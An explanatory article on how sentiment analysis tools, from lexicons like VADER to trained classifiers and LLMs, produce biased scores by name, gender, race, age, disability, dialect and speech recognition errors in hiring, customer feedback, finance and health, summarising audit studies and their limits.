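# Bias from sentiment analysis in hiring, customer feedback, finance and mental health

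## What a sentiment score is and how it enters a decision

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge how positive or negative a piece of text or speech is. It produces a sentiment score, which may be a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number, often between -1 and +1. Research on it grew quickly around 2000 with work on customer reviews, and the name comes from that work (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*). Companies still score reviews and support calls. Investors score news and earnings announcements, health researchers score forum posts, and some hiring software scores the language of applicants.

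A sentiment score is biased when it depends on something other than sentiment. Two equally satisfied customers can receive different scores because one mentions a disability or writes in a dialect that the software handles badly. If somebody acts on the scores, one customer is worse off for a reason unrelated to their opinion of the service.

### One sentence, three classifiers

A sentiment classifier is any system that assigns sentiment scores. Three main kinds are in use, and the sentence "The book was good." can illustrate how each works.

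The oldest kind of sentiment analysis uses a lexicon, a list of words with fixed sentiment values that a program adds up. VADER, a free lexicon for social media text, has just over 7,500 entries, and each value is the average of ten people's ratings on a scale from -4 to +4. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, "good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. In the sentence "The book was good", the other three words have no value, so the sum is 1.9. The program then scales the sum *s* to between -1 and +1 by dividing it by √(*s*² + 15). The result is 0.4404, the score shown for this sentence in VADER's *Python Code Example*. Further rules adjust the sum for negation, capital letters, exclamation marks and words like "very".

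Anyone can check that arithmetic word by word. The trade-off is that it handles context poorly, as *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) notes. In VADER's own examples, "At least it isn't a horrible book." scores 0.431, almost the same as "The book was good.", though few readers would consider them equal praise. The scores are close because the negation rule flips the value of "horrible" to a positive number and shrinks it by about a quarter.

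The second kind is a model trained on labelled text. People label thousands of examples as positive, neutral or negative, and training then adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels as closely as possible, without anyone assigning a value to words like "good". For the book sentence, the model might output probabilities of 0.93 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.02 for negative (these figures are invented). The user can take the most likely label, or subtract the negative probability from the positive one and get 0.91. This kind of model processes the whole sentence, so it can distinguish praise from faint praise, but it can also reproduce the labellers' habits. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* cites evidence that the scores are also affected by text length and formality, which are not sentiment.

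The third kind is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that a user can instruct in writing. The user asks whether the sentence is positive, neutral or negative, and the model outputs "positive". If the user asks for a whole number from -2 to +2 instead, the output is probably 1. The user needs no labelled examples, but changing the wording of the prompt can change the score.

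Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested all three kinds on the same 2,264 sentences of financial news. VADER matched the human labels 57% of the time, and a lexicon made for finance matched them 64% of the time. FinBERT-Tone, a model trained for financial text, reached 92%, and so did Qwen 2.5, a small general-purpose LLM with no special training for the task. Every annotator had agreed on these sentences, so they are the easy ones. On app reviews, *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a trained classifier matched human coders about 75% of the time, with most errors on the boundary between "neutral" and the other labels.

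The choice of classifier depends on the language and the type of text. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that models trained for the task outperformed prompted LLMs on Turkish text. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (Weitl-Harms and Hastings, 2026) tested product feedback in which people picked adjectives for a product and explained their choice. The LLMs' scores had a correlation of up to 0.97 with expert scores, while VADER and a model trained on tweets produced no statistically significant results, though the test had only 106 sets of responses. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to bias, because a classifier can be right 92% of the time and still do much worse on a group that wrote only a few of the test texts.

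### What the score is supposed to measure

Suppose a patient writes on a hospital's feedback form, "Thanks to the nurse who stayed with me, the worst night of my life was bearable." The patient felt miserable that night but has a very good opinion of the nurse, and different readers might hear gratitude or exhaustion in the tone. People use the word "sentiment" for the feeling, the opinion and the tone, and a single number cannot represent all three.

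Mohammad gives the harder example of "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis." The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader expressing no personal feeling, so the developer has to decide in advance whether such sentences count as negative or neutral. A text can also be negative overall and still support the thing it discusses, which *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) treats as one of the main reasons to keep detecting sentiment separate from detecting opinion of a target. Readers can also disagree about a text's tone. Fans of rival teams will hear the same match report differently, and Mohammad points out that a system would need information about the reader to predict this, which researchers have seldom tried. Using an LLM as a typical reader does not solve the problem. Messerschmidt et al. (2026) found that people and LLMs judged the same film reviews differently,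 including when the reviews used sarcasm or double negation.

Researchers usually do not state which of these meanings they intend. In *The Sentiment Problem*, Venkit, Srinath and colleagues (2023) reviewed 189 peer-reviewed papers and found that fewer than 5% try to define sentiment or sentiment analysis. Of the 60 papers that apply the technique to a practical problem, 31 explain the framework behind their scores and two define sentiment. Of the 62 published models and datasets, 18 explain a framework and two define sentiment. Those 62 use 11 different metrics. Some sort text into positive and negative, some into emotions such as joy and disgust, and others place it on a numerical scale. Outsiders often cannot work out the meaning from the software either, because only 15 of the 43 models came with source code and 16 with their training data.

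The survey also found that the word "sentiment" means different things in different fields. In finance it concerns expectations about a company or a market. The earliest use that Venkit and colleagues trace, from 2001, sorted opinions about stocks on a message board. In medicine, the most common area among the 60 applied papers, researchers want to know how individual people react to illness and treatment. The reviewers worry that health researchers adopted a method designed for finance and product reviews without asking whether it measures what a clinician needs. The survey shows that a buyer usually cannot look up what a score means. It does not prove that any particular health score is wrong, since a paper can measure something well without defining it, and the reviewers did not set out to cover everything published. Definitions have not become much more precise since then. *Large Language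 Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a later survey, still defines the goal as finding the writer's "attitude or emotional tone".

Even in finance, where the target is fairly clear, a classifier that matches human labels is not necessarily useful. Bisharat and Hean also used twelve classifiers to score 221 earnings announcements from 15 large US companies. Several of the scores were associated with earnings surprises, meaning how far profits beat or missed analysts' forecasts. None of the scores was significantly associated with the share price's movement the next day, even those from classifiers that were nearly perfect on the labelled sentences. Similarly, a classifier may reproduce human labels for "enthusiastic" very well, but an employer would still need separate evidence that enthusiasm in an interview predicts good work.

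### From text to decision

Somebody has to choose how to process a score before anyone uses it, and these choices get little attention. For example, "The book was good." scores 0.4404. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), a study of health-forum posts, counts lexicon scores between -0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, which would make this sentence positive. VADER's *About the Scoring* lists 0.5 as a typical boundary for "positive", which would make the same score neutral.

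The score can then be used in several ways. It may become a feature, meaning one of many inputs to another model, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay. That model learns how much weight to give the score, and the people running it may never look at the score itself. The score may also be used to rank applications, as when a recruiter reads the top twenty out of five hundred. In a ranking, the absolute value hardly matters, and a small change can move an applicant past many others with similar scores.

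Sentiment scores from customer feedback usually enter a decision as averages. A company might, for example, average the scores of all the reviews that mention one employee. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) shows how many choices go into an average. The study converted the outputs of five classifiers into a coarse score (negative, neutral or positive) and a graded score that also reflected strength, then averaged each by day. The coarse score counts a furious message and a mildly annoyed one the same. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out over many messages, but not of errors that always run in the same direction. An employee whose customers write in a style that the classifier scores too low will therefore have a low average however many reviews come in.

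The last route is an alert, where a program monitors incoming text and notifies someone when a score falls below a set level, for instance when a student's messages to a counselling service turn very negative. Most scores have no effect, so the alerts depend on how the classifier behaves at the extreme negative end of the scale.

Alerts need a cut-off, and so do most rankings and averages once somebody acts on them. A cut-off is the score above or below which a person is selected, flagged or passed over, and it can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in results. Someone may still review the result before a decision is made. How much protection that gives depends on whether the reviewer reads the original text or only sees the score.

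The systems described so far compute an explicit sentiment score, which someone can in principle record and test. Many systems that judge people's language have no such score. Some count sentiment-like word features, such as positive words or hedges like "maybe" in an interview transcript, and use the counts to predict job performance. An LLM can rate a job application from 1 to 10 without even these counts, and it may write a warmer summary and give a higher mark to one applicant than to another with the same qualifications. A favourable or unfavourable tone is implicit in that judgement, but there is no sentiment score to inspect, so an auditor can find the difference only by changing the application and checking whether the rating changes. Evidence about one of these kinds of system does not automatically apply to the others, so a biased lexicon is a reason to test an LLM that screens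 applications but does not show that the LLM is biased.

### When a difference counts as bias

Measurement bias is systematic error that makes a score less accurate for one group or shifts that group's scores up or down. A shift appears as a score gap, the average difference in score between groups whose texts deserve the same score. Differences justified by the texts don't count. If a restaurant serves its disabled customers worse than others, their reviews will be more negative, and a classifier that gives them lower scores is working properly.

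A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it produces markedly worse outcomes for a protected group, such as people of one race or sex. US hiring rules use the phrase "adverse impact", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) defines as a "substantially different rate of selection" that works to a group's disadvantage. The selection rate is the share of a group that passes the cut-off. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass, the women's rate of 42% is 70% of the men's rate of 60%.

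That would fail the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law. Under its guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are very small. Failing the rule is a warning sign and does not by itself settle whether an employer broke the law. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the underlying question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job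 requires.

People who call a classifier fair may be using any of three standards. The first is equal treatment of paired texts, which a paired-sentence test checks by changing only a group-related word or style in a text and comparing the two scores. TextBlob, another lexicon-based tool, fails this test. Venkit and colleagues report that it scores "I am a tall person" at 0.00 and "I am a blind person" at -0.50. The second standard is equal accuracy, meaning that the classifier is right equally often for each group. Testing this requires real texts from each group and trustworthy labels for them, which are much harder to obtain than a list of paired sentences. The third is equal outcomes, meaning that the groups are selected at the same or nearly the same rate.

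A classifier can meet one of these fairness criteria and fail another. A classifier that labels every text neutral will pass every paired-sentence test but is useless. One that mislabels 10% of the texts from each group is equally accurate for both, but if its errors score one group too low and the other too high, the selection rates will differ. An employer can equalise the rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but then two applicants with identical scores may get different decisions.

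## Scores that change with the person mentioned

"The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking" describe the same feeling, so a sentiment classifier should give them the same score, but many don't. A first name, or a word such as "old" or "blind", can raise or lower a score even when the sentence expresses no opinion of that person. This bias depends on the person the text mentions, whoever wrote it, so a white customer's review can score lower because it names a Black employee.

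### How a name acquires sentiment

A lexicon's scores can change with the person mentioned because each word has one fixed value. "Blind" is scored the same in "blind rage" as in a description of a blind neighbour, and "black" is scored the same in "a black mood" as in "a black person". *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) showed that TextBlob, which marks down the word "blind", also scores "My neighbour is a black person" at -0.16 and "My neighbour is a beautiful person" at 0.85.

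Trained classifiers have no such list, but many start from word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a long row of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. If news reports mention a name mostly in stories about crime, the name's numbers end up close to those of crime words. A classifier that has learned to score crime words as negative will then score the name a little lower too.

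*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2019) measured these associations in seven widely used sets of embeddings. It compared opposed groups of words, such as first names popular among African Americans and among white Americans, to see which group lay closer to the positive words in a list of 3,623 positive and negative terms. In most of the embeddings, African American names lay closer to the negative words, as did words for old age, working-class people, Muslims and political conservatives. Words for women mostly lay closer to the positive terms than words for men did, though men's and women's first names were about equally close.

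The associations come from what people write about. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, examined 4,889 online comments that mention mental illness and looked for words that are unusually common in them. "Homeless" was more over-represented than "treatment" or "medication", and "guns" and "drugs" also ranked high. Public debate does connect these subjects, but this connection becomes a problem when a classifier applies it to a sentence about somebody's well-managed depression.

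Labelled examples can add further associations. Researchers often collect tweets by searching for emotion words and then ask people to label them. If "my dad" often appears in the tweets found with "furious", a classifier will learn that "dad" predicts anger. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, could isolate this effect because they had built a simple classifier that learned only from such tweets, without a lexicon or embeddings. It still scored men and women differently. Its race differences were under 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 and favoured African American names, whereas most of the more elaborate systems did the opposite.

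### Race and gender in 219 systems

Those more elaborate systems were entries in a 2018 research competition, and they remain the largest group of sentiment classifiers to go through a single paired-sentence test. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven sentence templates with a gap for a person, which could be filled with any of 60 names and phrases: 20 African American first names, 20 European American first names, and ten matched pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter". Seven of the templates also had a gap for one of 20 emotion words. The other four were neutral, like "I saw Darnell in the market." The full set, named the Equity Evaluation Corpus, has 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

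Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of outputs. Each system had to predict, from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive it was. The organisers gave teams the corpus as an extra test set without saying where it came from, so nobody could tune a system to pass. For each system, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 pairs of scores averaged over names for race. The table shows how many systems gave consistently higher scores to each group.

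| Task (number of systems) | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gender gap | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (46) | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear (46) | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy (45) | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness (46) | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positivity (36) | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

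Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems gave significantly different scores to sentences about women and men. The race results follow a familiar stereotype. Of 36 systems, 29 scored sentences with European American names as more positive, and most systems scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness. The gender results are less one-sided, since sentences about women more often scored higher than sentences about men for both positivity and anger.

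Among systems with a significant gender gap, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, and the race differences were smaller. A test with more than a thousand pairs will detect even a very slight difference if it is consistent enough, so the figure of 86% of systems should be reported with the size of the gap. Scores for individual pairs differed by up to 0.34 when one gender word changed.

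Systems without a significant gender gap could still have large differences within individual pairs. On anger, the twelve systems without a significant gap had typical differences of about 0.04 within a pair, roughly twice as large as those of the other systems, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of the systems without a significant gap also scored real tweets poorly. An average near zero is weak reassurance unless the individual differences are small too, because a worker with one bad score gets no benefit from an error in somebody else's favour.

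### Age and disability

Short template sentences have little of the variety of real writing, as Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) also point out in *BTC-SAM*. In 2018, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues used real sentences for *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They took 121 sentences from a blogging community of older adults, such as "It also upsets me when I realize that society expects this from old people." They replaced "old" with "young" and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. Across the tools, the "young" versions were 66% more likely to score positive than neutral, but they were not significantly less likely to score negative.

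The 66% figure comes from a statistical model that pools all 15 tools, and it mostly describes lexicons. The model includes a correction of 0.59 for tools trained on labelled text. Multiplying 1.66 by 0.59 gives 0.98, so the advantage of "young" disappears for those tools. When Díaz and colleagues analysed each tool separately, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to score the "young" version as positive. Some swaps also change the meaning of a sentence, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", which makes little sense with "young" in it.

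Díaz and colleagues then tested words that only hint at age, which they found by doing arithmetic on word embeddings. Starting from "stubborn", subtracting "young" and adding "old" gives "obstinate", while the reverse gives "courageous". They made older and younger versions of 500 common adjectives this way and put them into simple sentences. The older versions were 0.91 times as likely to score positive as a neutral synonym, and the younger versions 1.09 times. These effects were weaker than the effect of "old" itself but more widespread, with 12 of the 15 tools less likely to score the older adjectives as positive. In a separate experiment, they traced one trained classifier's bias to its labelled tweets about "old" and "young". Leaving those tweets out almost eliminated the bias.

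Venkit and Wilson built a set of sentences to test for disability bias, called BITS, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments. The first version had 1,126 sentences, and Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, expanded it to 1,920. A typical template is "My … neighbour has a butterfly garden", where the gap is filled with a disability term, a term for people without a disability, or an ordinary adjective. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from -1 to +1, when such a term is added to the sentence.

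| Tool | Clinical terms ("hearing loss") | Everyday terms ("deaf") | No disability ("neurotypical") | Ordinary adjectives ("new") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| Google Cloud | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| DistilBERT | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.05 |

VADER gives lower scores to clinical terms for disability and TextBlob to everyday ones, as expected from tools whose word lists have different entries. Part of VADER's drop probably comes from words like "loss" and "depression", which are negative in most other contexts. DistilBERT, a small neural network, gives lower scores to both kinds of terms. The evidence of bias in Google's commercial service is much weaker, because ordinary adjectives lowered its scores as much as disability terms did. When Venkit and colleagues put the terms into real posts from Reddit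 and Twitter, VADER's average score was -0.27 with clinical terms and 0.02 with terms for people without a disability.

Hutchinson and colleagues had tested an earlier version of Google's service on 1,000 Reddit sentences, replacing "he" or "she" with phrases such as "a deaf person". Phrases that disability organisations recommend lowered the score by 0.04 on average, and phrases they advise against lowered it by 0.06. But "a person without a disability" lowered it by 0.05, so the average drop is little evidence of an effect specific to disability. Some drops were larger, at 0.14 for recommended phrases for people with Down's syndrome and 0.27 for the word "invalid". The paper opens with toxicity scores of 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness" and 0.03 for "I am a tall person". Toxicity scores are meant for finding abusive comments, so these figures should not be cited as sentiment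 scores.

### What current LLMs do

These results come from software from 2021 or earlier, though VADER and TextBlob are still in use. LLMs learn from far more text, and their developers also train them to avoid offensive stereotypes, so they may not show the same gaps.

The closest study to a repeat of the 2018 test covers only small models. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) had four open LLMs rate the strength of emotion in sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus from 1 to 100. All four gave marginally higher scores to sentences about women. Mistral 7B consistently gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, while Phi-3.5 gave slightly higher scores to those with African American names. Which group Llama scored higher depended on the emotion.

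Names of real people have a clearer effect. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from news reports and asked seven LLMs, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the politician. In one sentence, the politician "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which should count as praise whoever is named. For each sentence, they measured how much the labels varied between names using entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label. Average entropy was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. Left-wing and centrist politicians got more positive labels than right-wing and far-right ones.

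The gaps were larger in the bigger models. Replacing the politicians' names with plausible invented ones made the labels more consistent, which suggests that the models were influenced by associations with particular people. The study is therefore a better guide to reviews of a well-known chef than to reviews of an unknown waiter. Another limitation is that the models date from around 2024.

For unknown people, the best recent evidence is from Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Törnberg gave 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographies that differed only in the first name, and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. These are judgements of character, which are close to sentiment but not the same. Eighteen of the models were more likely to call a person with a Black name aggressive, by 1.2 percentage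 points on average, though the gap was significant in only one of them. Eighteen were less likely to call that person self-disciplined, by 6 points, and there seven were significant. (Dialect had a far larger effect than names.)

The direction reversed for hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 and 7.6 points respectively. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the bias that outsiders check most often, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't examine how the models were trained. An employer who tested only for hireability would conclude that the model favours minority applicants and would miss the lower marks for self-discipline.

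Other audits also found reversals, and some found no significant effect. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that LLMs rated the same joke up to 1.5 points more harmful on a five-point scale when the teller belonged to a privileged group. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the gender in an image caption did not significantly change how often any of six models, including GPT-5-mini, chose the label "suffering".

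Null results like this depend on what the researchers compared. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often ten models attributed a stereotypically masculine or feminine phrase to the other gender. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference between the two kinds of phrase. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had low rates for both kinds, so they seem to have stereotyped men and women about equally. Of the five models that did show a difference, three had a higher rate for one kind of phrase and two for the other.

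The size of the bias depends heavily on the model, and accuracy is again a poor guide to it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four LLMs on hate speech, all of them at least 95% accurate on a standard test. Changing only the group under attack flipped the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for one model and 0.9% for another. Bias also depends on the sentence. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six LLMs choose between first names to fill a blank. They found an overall preference for white names and for less masculine ones, which varied strongly from sentence to sentence.

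The 2018 pattern of African American names consistently scoring as less positive no longer holds across models and tasks. Identity words still change the outputs of many LLMs, usually by a little, and a buyer can't predict the direction without testing the model on its intended task. The question is open for age and disability, because none of these audits repeats the "old" and "young" swaps or BITS on a current LLM. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for caution. The four LLMs it tested on finding prejudice against autistic people in text tended to react to keywords and misread the context, as lexicons also do.

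### When the flaw matters

A word that shifts sentiment scores does harm when it appears in some people's texts but not others' and someone compares the scores, as with job applications. Suppose a form asks about a challenge the applicant overcame. One person writes about a difficult client and another about learning to work after losing their sight. The second answer may have to mention blindness several times, and a short answer has few other words to dilute the effect. Leaving the subject out would make the answer worse. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that people with disabilities are more likely to write about disability, so the penalty falls mostly on them.

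When customers mention a worker by name, the name can shift the score of every review in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove the shift. Many of these reviews are neutral statements, like "Lakisha processed my refund." Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that gender words tended to affect scores more in neutral sentences, which have no emotion words for the classifier to use. A company can replace names with a placeholder before scoring, but it can't replace "wheelchair" in a complaint about a locked ramp, because the word is part of the complaint.

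The flaw matters much less when every text contains the same word. A care home can still see whether its own reviews are improving from month to month, because "old" and "elderly" lower the scores by a similar amount each month. If its owner compares those scores with a nursery's, the care home may look worse only because its reviews mention old people. Díaz and colleagues raise the same concern about opinion research, where a biased tool could make people seem more hostile to Medicare or Social Security than they are.

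## Scores that change with the person writing or speaking

A person can also get the wrong score without mentioning any group, because of how they write or talk. Sentiment classifiers work best on the kind of English most common in their word lists and training texts. Someone who speaks a dialect, learned English as a second language or tends to understate things may express the same satisfaction as someone else in words that score differently. If they speak instead of typing, software first turns the speech into text, and its mistakes carry over into the score.

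Understatement is the simplest case. Suppose two diners enjoyed a meal equally. One says it was great, and the other, who rarely gives stronger praise, says it wasn't horrible. VADER's rules give the first comment a score of 0.62 and the second 0.43. A classifier has only the words, so it can't allow for the second diner's habit of understatement as a friend would. If customers in one region tend to understate, a restaurant there will have lower average scores than an equally good one elsewhere.

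### One compliment, two errors

Suppose a customer phones a delivery company and says of the driver, "He a great-ass driver," meaning that he is a really great driver. The sentence has two features of African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. It leaves out "is" and adds "-ass" to the adjective "great" to strengthen it.

Suppose the company uses VADER's scaling formula with a simple lexicon that scores "great" at 3.1, as VADER does, and "ass" at -2.5, VADER's value for "horrible". The lexicon has no values for the other words.

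| Text | Sum of word values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same opinion in standard English: "He is a great driver" | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| A correct transcript of the call: "He a great ass driver" | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| A transcript with one wrong word: "He a late ass driver" | -2.5 | -0.54 |

The lexicon counts the intensifier "-ass" as an insult, and the speech recognition transcribes "great" as "late". Together, these errors turn a compliment into a complaint. A trained classifier or an LLM might handle "-ass" correctly, but it could not reliably recover the missing "great". A manager who checked the transcript would probably agree with the low score, because only the recording shows what the customer said.

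### Speech recognition

The usual measure of transcription mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. In the example it is one in five, or 0.20.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured the word error rate of services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used nearly 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, which human experts had also transcribed. The average rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five services made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 0.45 and 0.23. If a rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were unusable,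 compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

The cause seems to have been pronunciation. The services' vocabularies included almost all the words both groups used, and the gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Dialect also mattered more than race itself. Black interviewees in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate of 0.20 was close to the rates for white speakers in California.

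Those services are now out of date, but a more recent test also found a large gap. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) examined conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review. A conversation in a patient's home is probably harder to transcribe than a research interview, so the higher rates don't show that the software got worse.

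A word error rate doesn't translate directly into an error in sentiment, because most words, such as "a" in the customer's sentence, have no sentiment value. Losing "great" would ruin the score. Suppose the software gets sentiment words wrong as often as other words, and each sentence contains one sentiment word. At the 2020 rates, it would lose that word in up to about a third of Black speakers' sentences and a fifth of white speakers' sentences. Many of those sentences would then score as neutral, which would lower satisfied customers' scores and raise dissatisfied customers' scores, so a group's average might barely change. But a hospital that looked for very negative scores would miss a larger share of complaints from Black patients than from white patients.

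### Second-language word choice

People writing in a second language tend to choose cognates, words that resemble words in their first language. A French speaker is more likely than a German speaker to write "fatigue" instead of "weariness". *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa, 2019) tested whether this preference changes sentiment scores.

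They paired English nouns of French, Spanish or Italian origin (cognates) with common synonyms, such as "deficit" with "shortage". They put each noun into the sentence "Talking about … made me feel …" with each of 40 words for anger, fear, joy or sadness. The 292 French pairs alone produced 23,360 sentences. For each lexicon tool, the table shows how many of the four emotions had significantly different scores for cognates and their synonyms.

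| Origin of the cognates | Word pairs | VADER | Afinn | TextBlob | SentimentR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 292 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spanish | 32 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Italian | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the words in the Italian pairs was in any of the lexicons, so no tool could give the two words in a pair different scores, and the Italian result isn't evidence of fair treatment. Lexicon size seems to matter for French too. SentimentR, which has the largest of the four lexicons, gave the two words different scores in 133 of the 292 pairs, while TextBlob, which has the smallest, did so in only 19.

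The study shows that a choice between near-synonyms can change a lexicon's score, but not that this puts French speakers at a disadvantage. Zhiltsova and colleagues report which differences were significant but not how large they were, and they describe the scores for French cognates as more extreme, which could mean higher or lower. The study's single template also leaves out the unusual grammar and spelling found in real second-language writing.

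### Dialect and false anger

Trained classifiers and LLMs can misread dialect too. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014 and measured how many features of African American English each contained. People then labelled 875 of the tweets for seven emotions. The researchers used everyone's labels except for tweets with many dialect features, where they used only those of three African American annotators fluent in the dialect.

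SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, falsely detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with little or no dialect and 60% of those with many dialect features. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from 2024, made fewer mistakes overall, but it was 2.8 times as likely to falsely detect anger in the dialect tweets as in the others, and four times as likely to miss joy.

SpanEmo's rates depend partly on the study's very low cut-off, a score of 0.05, for counting an emotion as present. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms for both kinds of tweet. The study also has the weakness that only one or two people labelled each dialect tweet. But the fluent annotators reported more anger than the others did, which should reduce the number of false alarms, so their labels can't easily explain why the dialect tweets had so many.

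Swearing probably explains part of the gap. The suffix "-ass" and the n-word were more strongly associated with the models' outputs and with the labels of annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with the labels of fluent annotators. A classifier that treats these words as hostile will mistake a lot of joking between friends for anger.

Dialect grammar can also make LLMs less accurate. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote test questions using the grammar of several dialects. The African American English versions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Leaving out "is" or "are" was one of three grammar rules that accounted for much of the loss across several dialects.

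Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, report that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, responded to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets, though it had answered the standard English version correctly. Neither study tested sentiment, but a model that misses the meaning of a sentence is unlikely to judge its sentiment reliably.

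### What models infer about the writer

An LLM can also interpret a text correctly and still rate its writer lower because of dialect. The main experiments on dialect test for this by measuring the adjectives and decisions that a model attaches to a speaker. This is related to sentiment scoring but not the same, since a model might associate a customer's dialect with the word "lazy" and still correctly label the customer's review as positive. The results are therefore most relevant to systems that use an LLM to evaluate people, such as job applicants.

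In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its pair begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into phrases such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared how probable the models rated each adjective as the next word.

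None of the texts mentioned race, but the older models associated the dialect with words like "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". All the models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

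When the prompts named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had made these associations more favourable but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. An audit that changes only names or group words can therefore miss bias against dialect. Törnberg's 2026 test of 19 newer LLMs supports this, since dialect had a far larger effect than first names.

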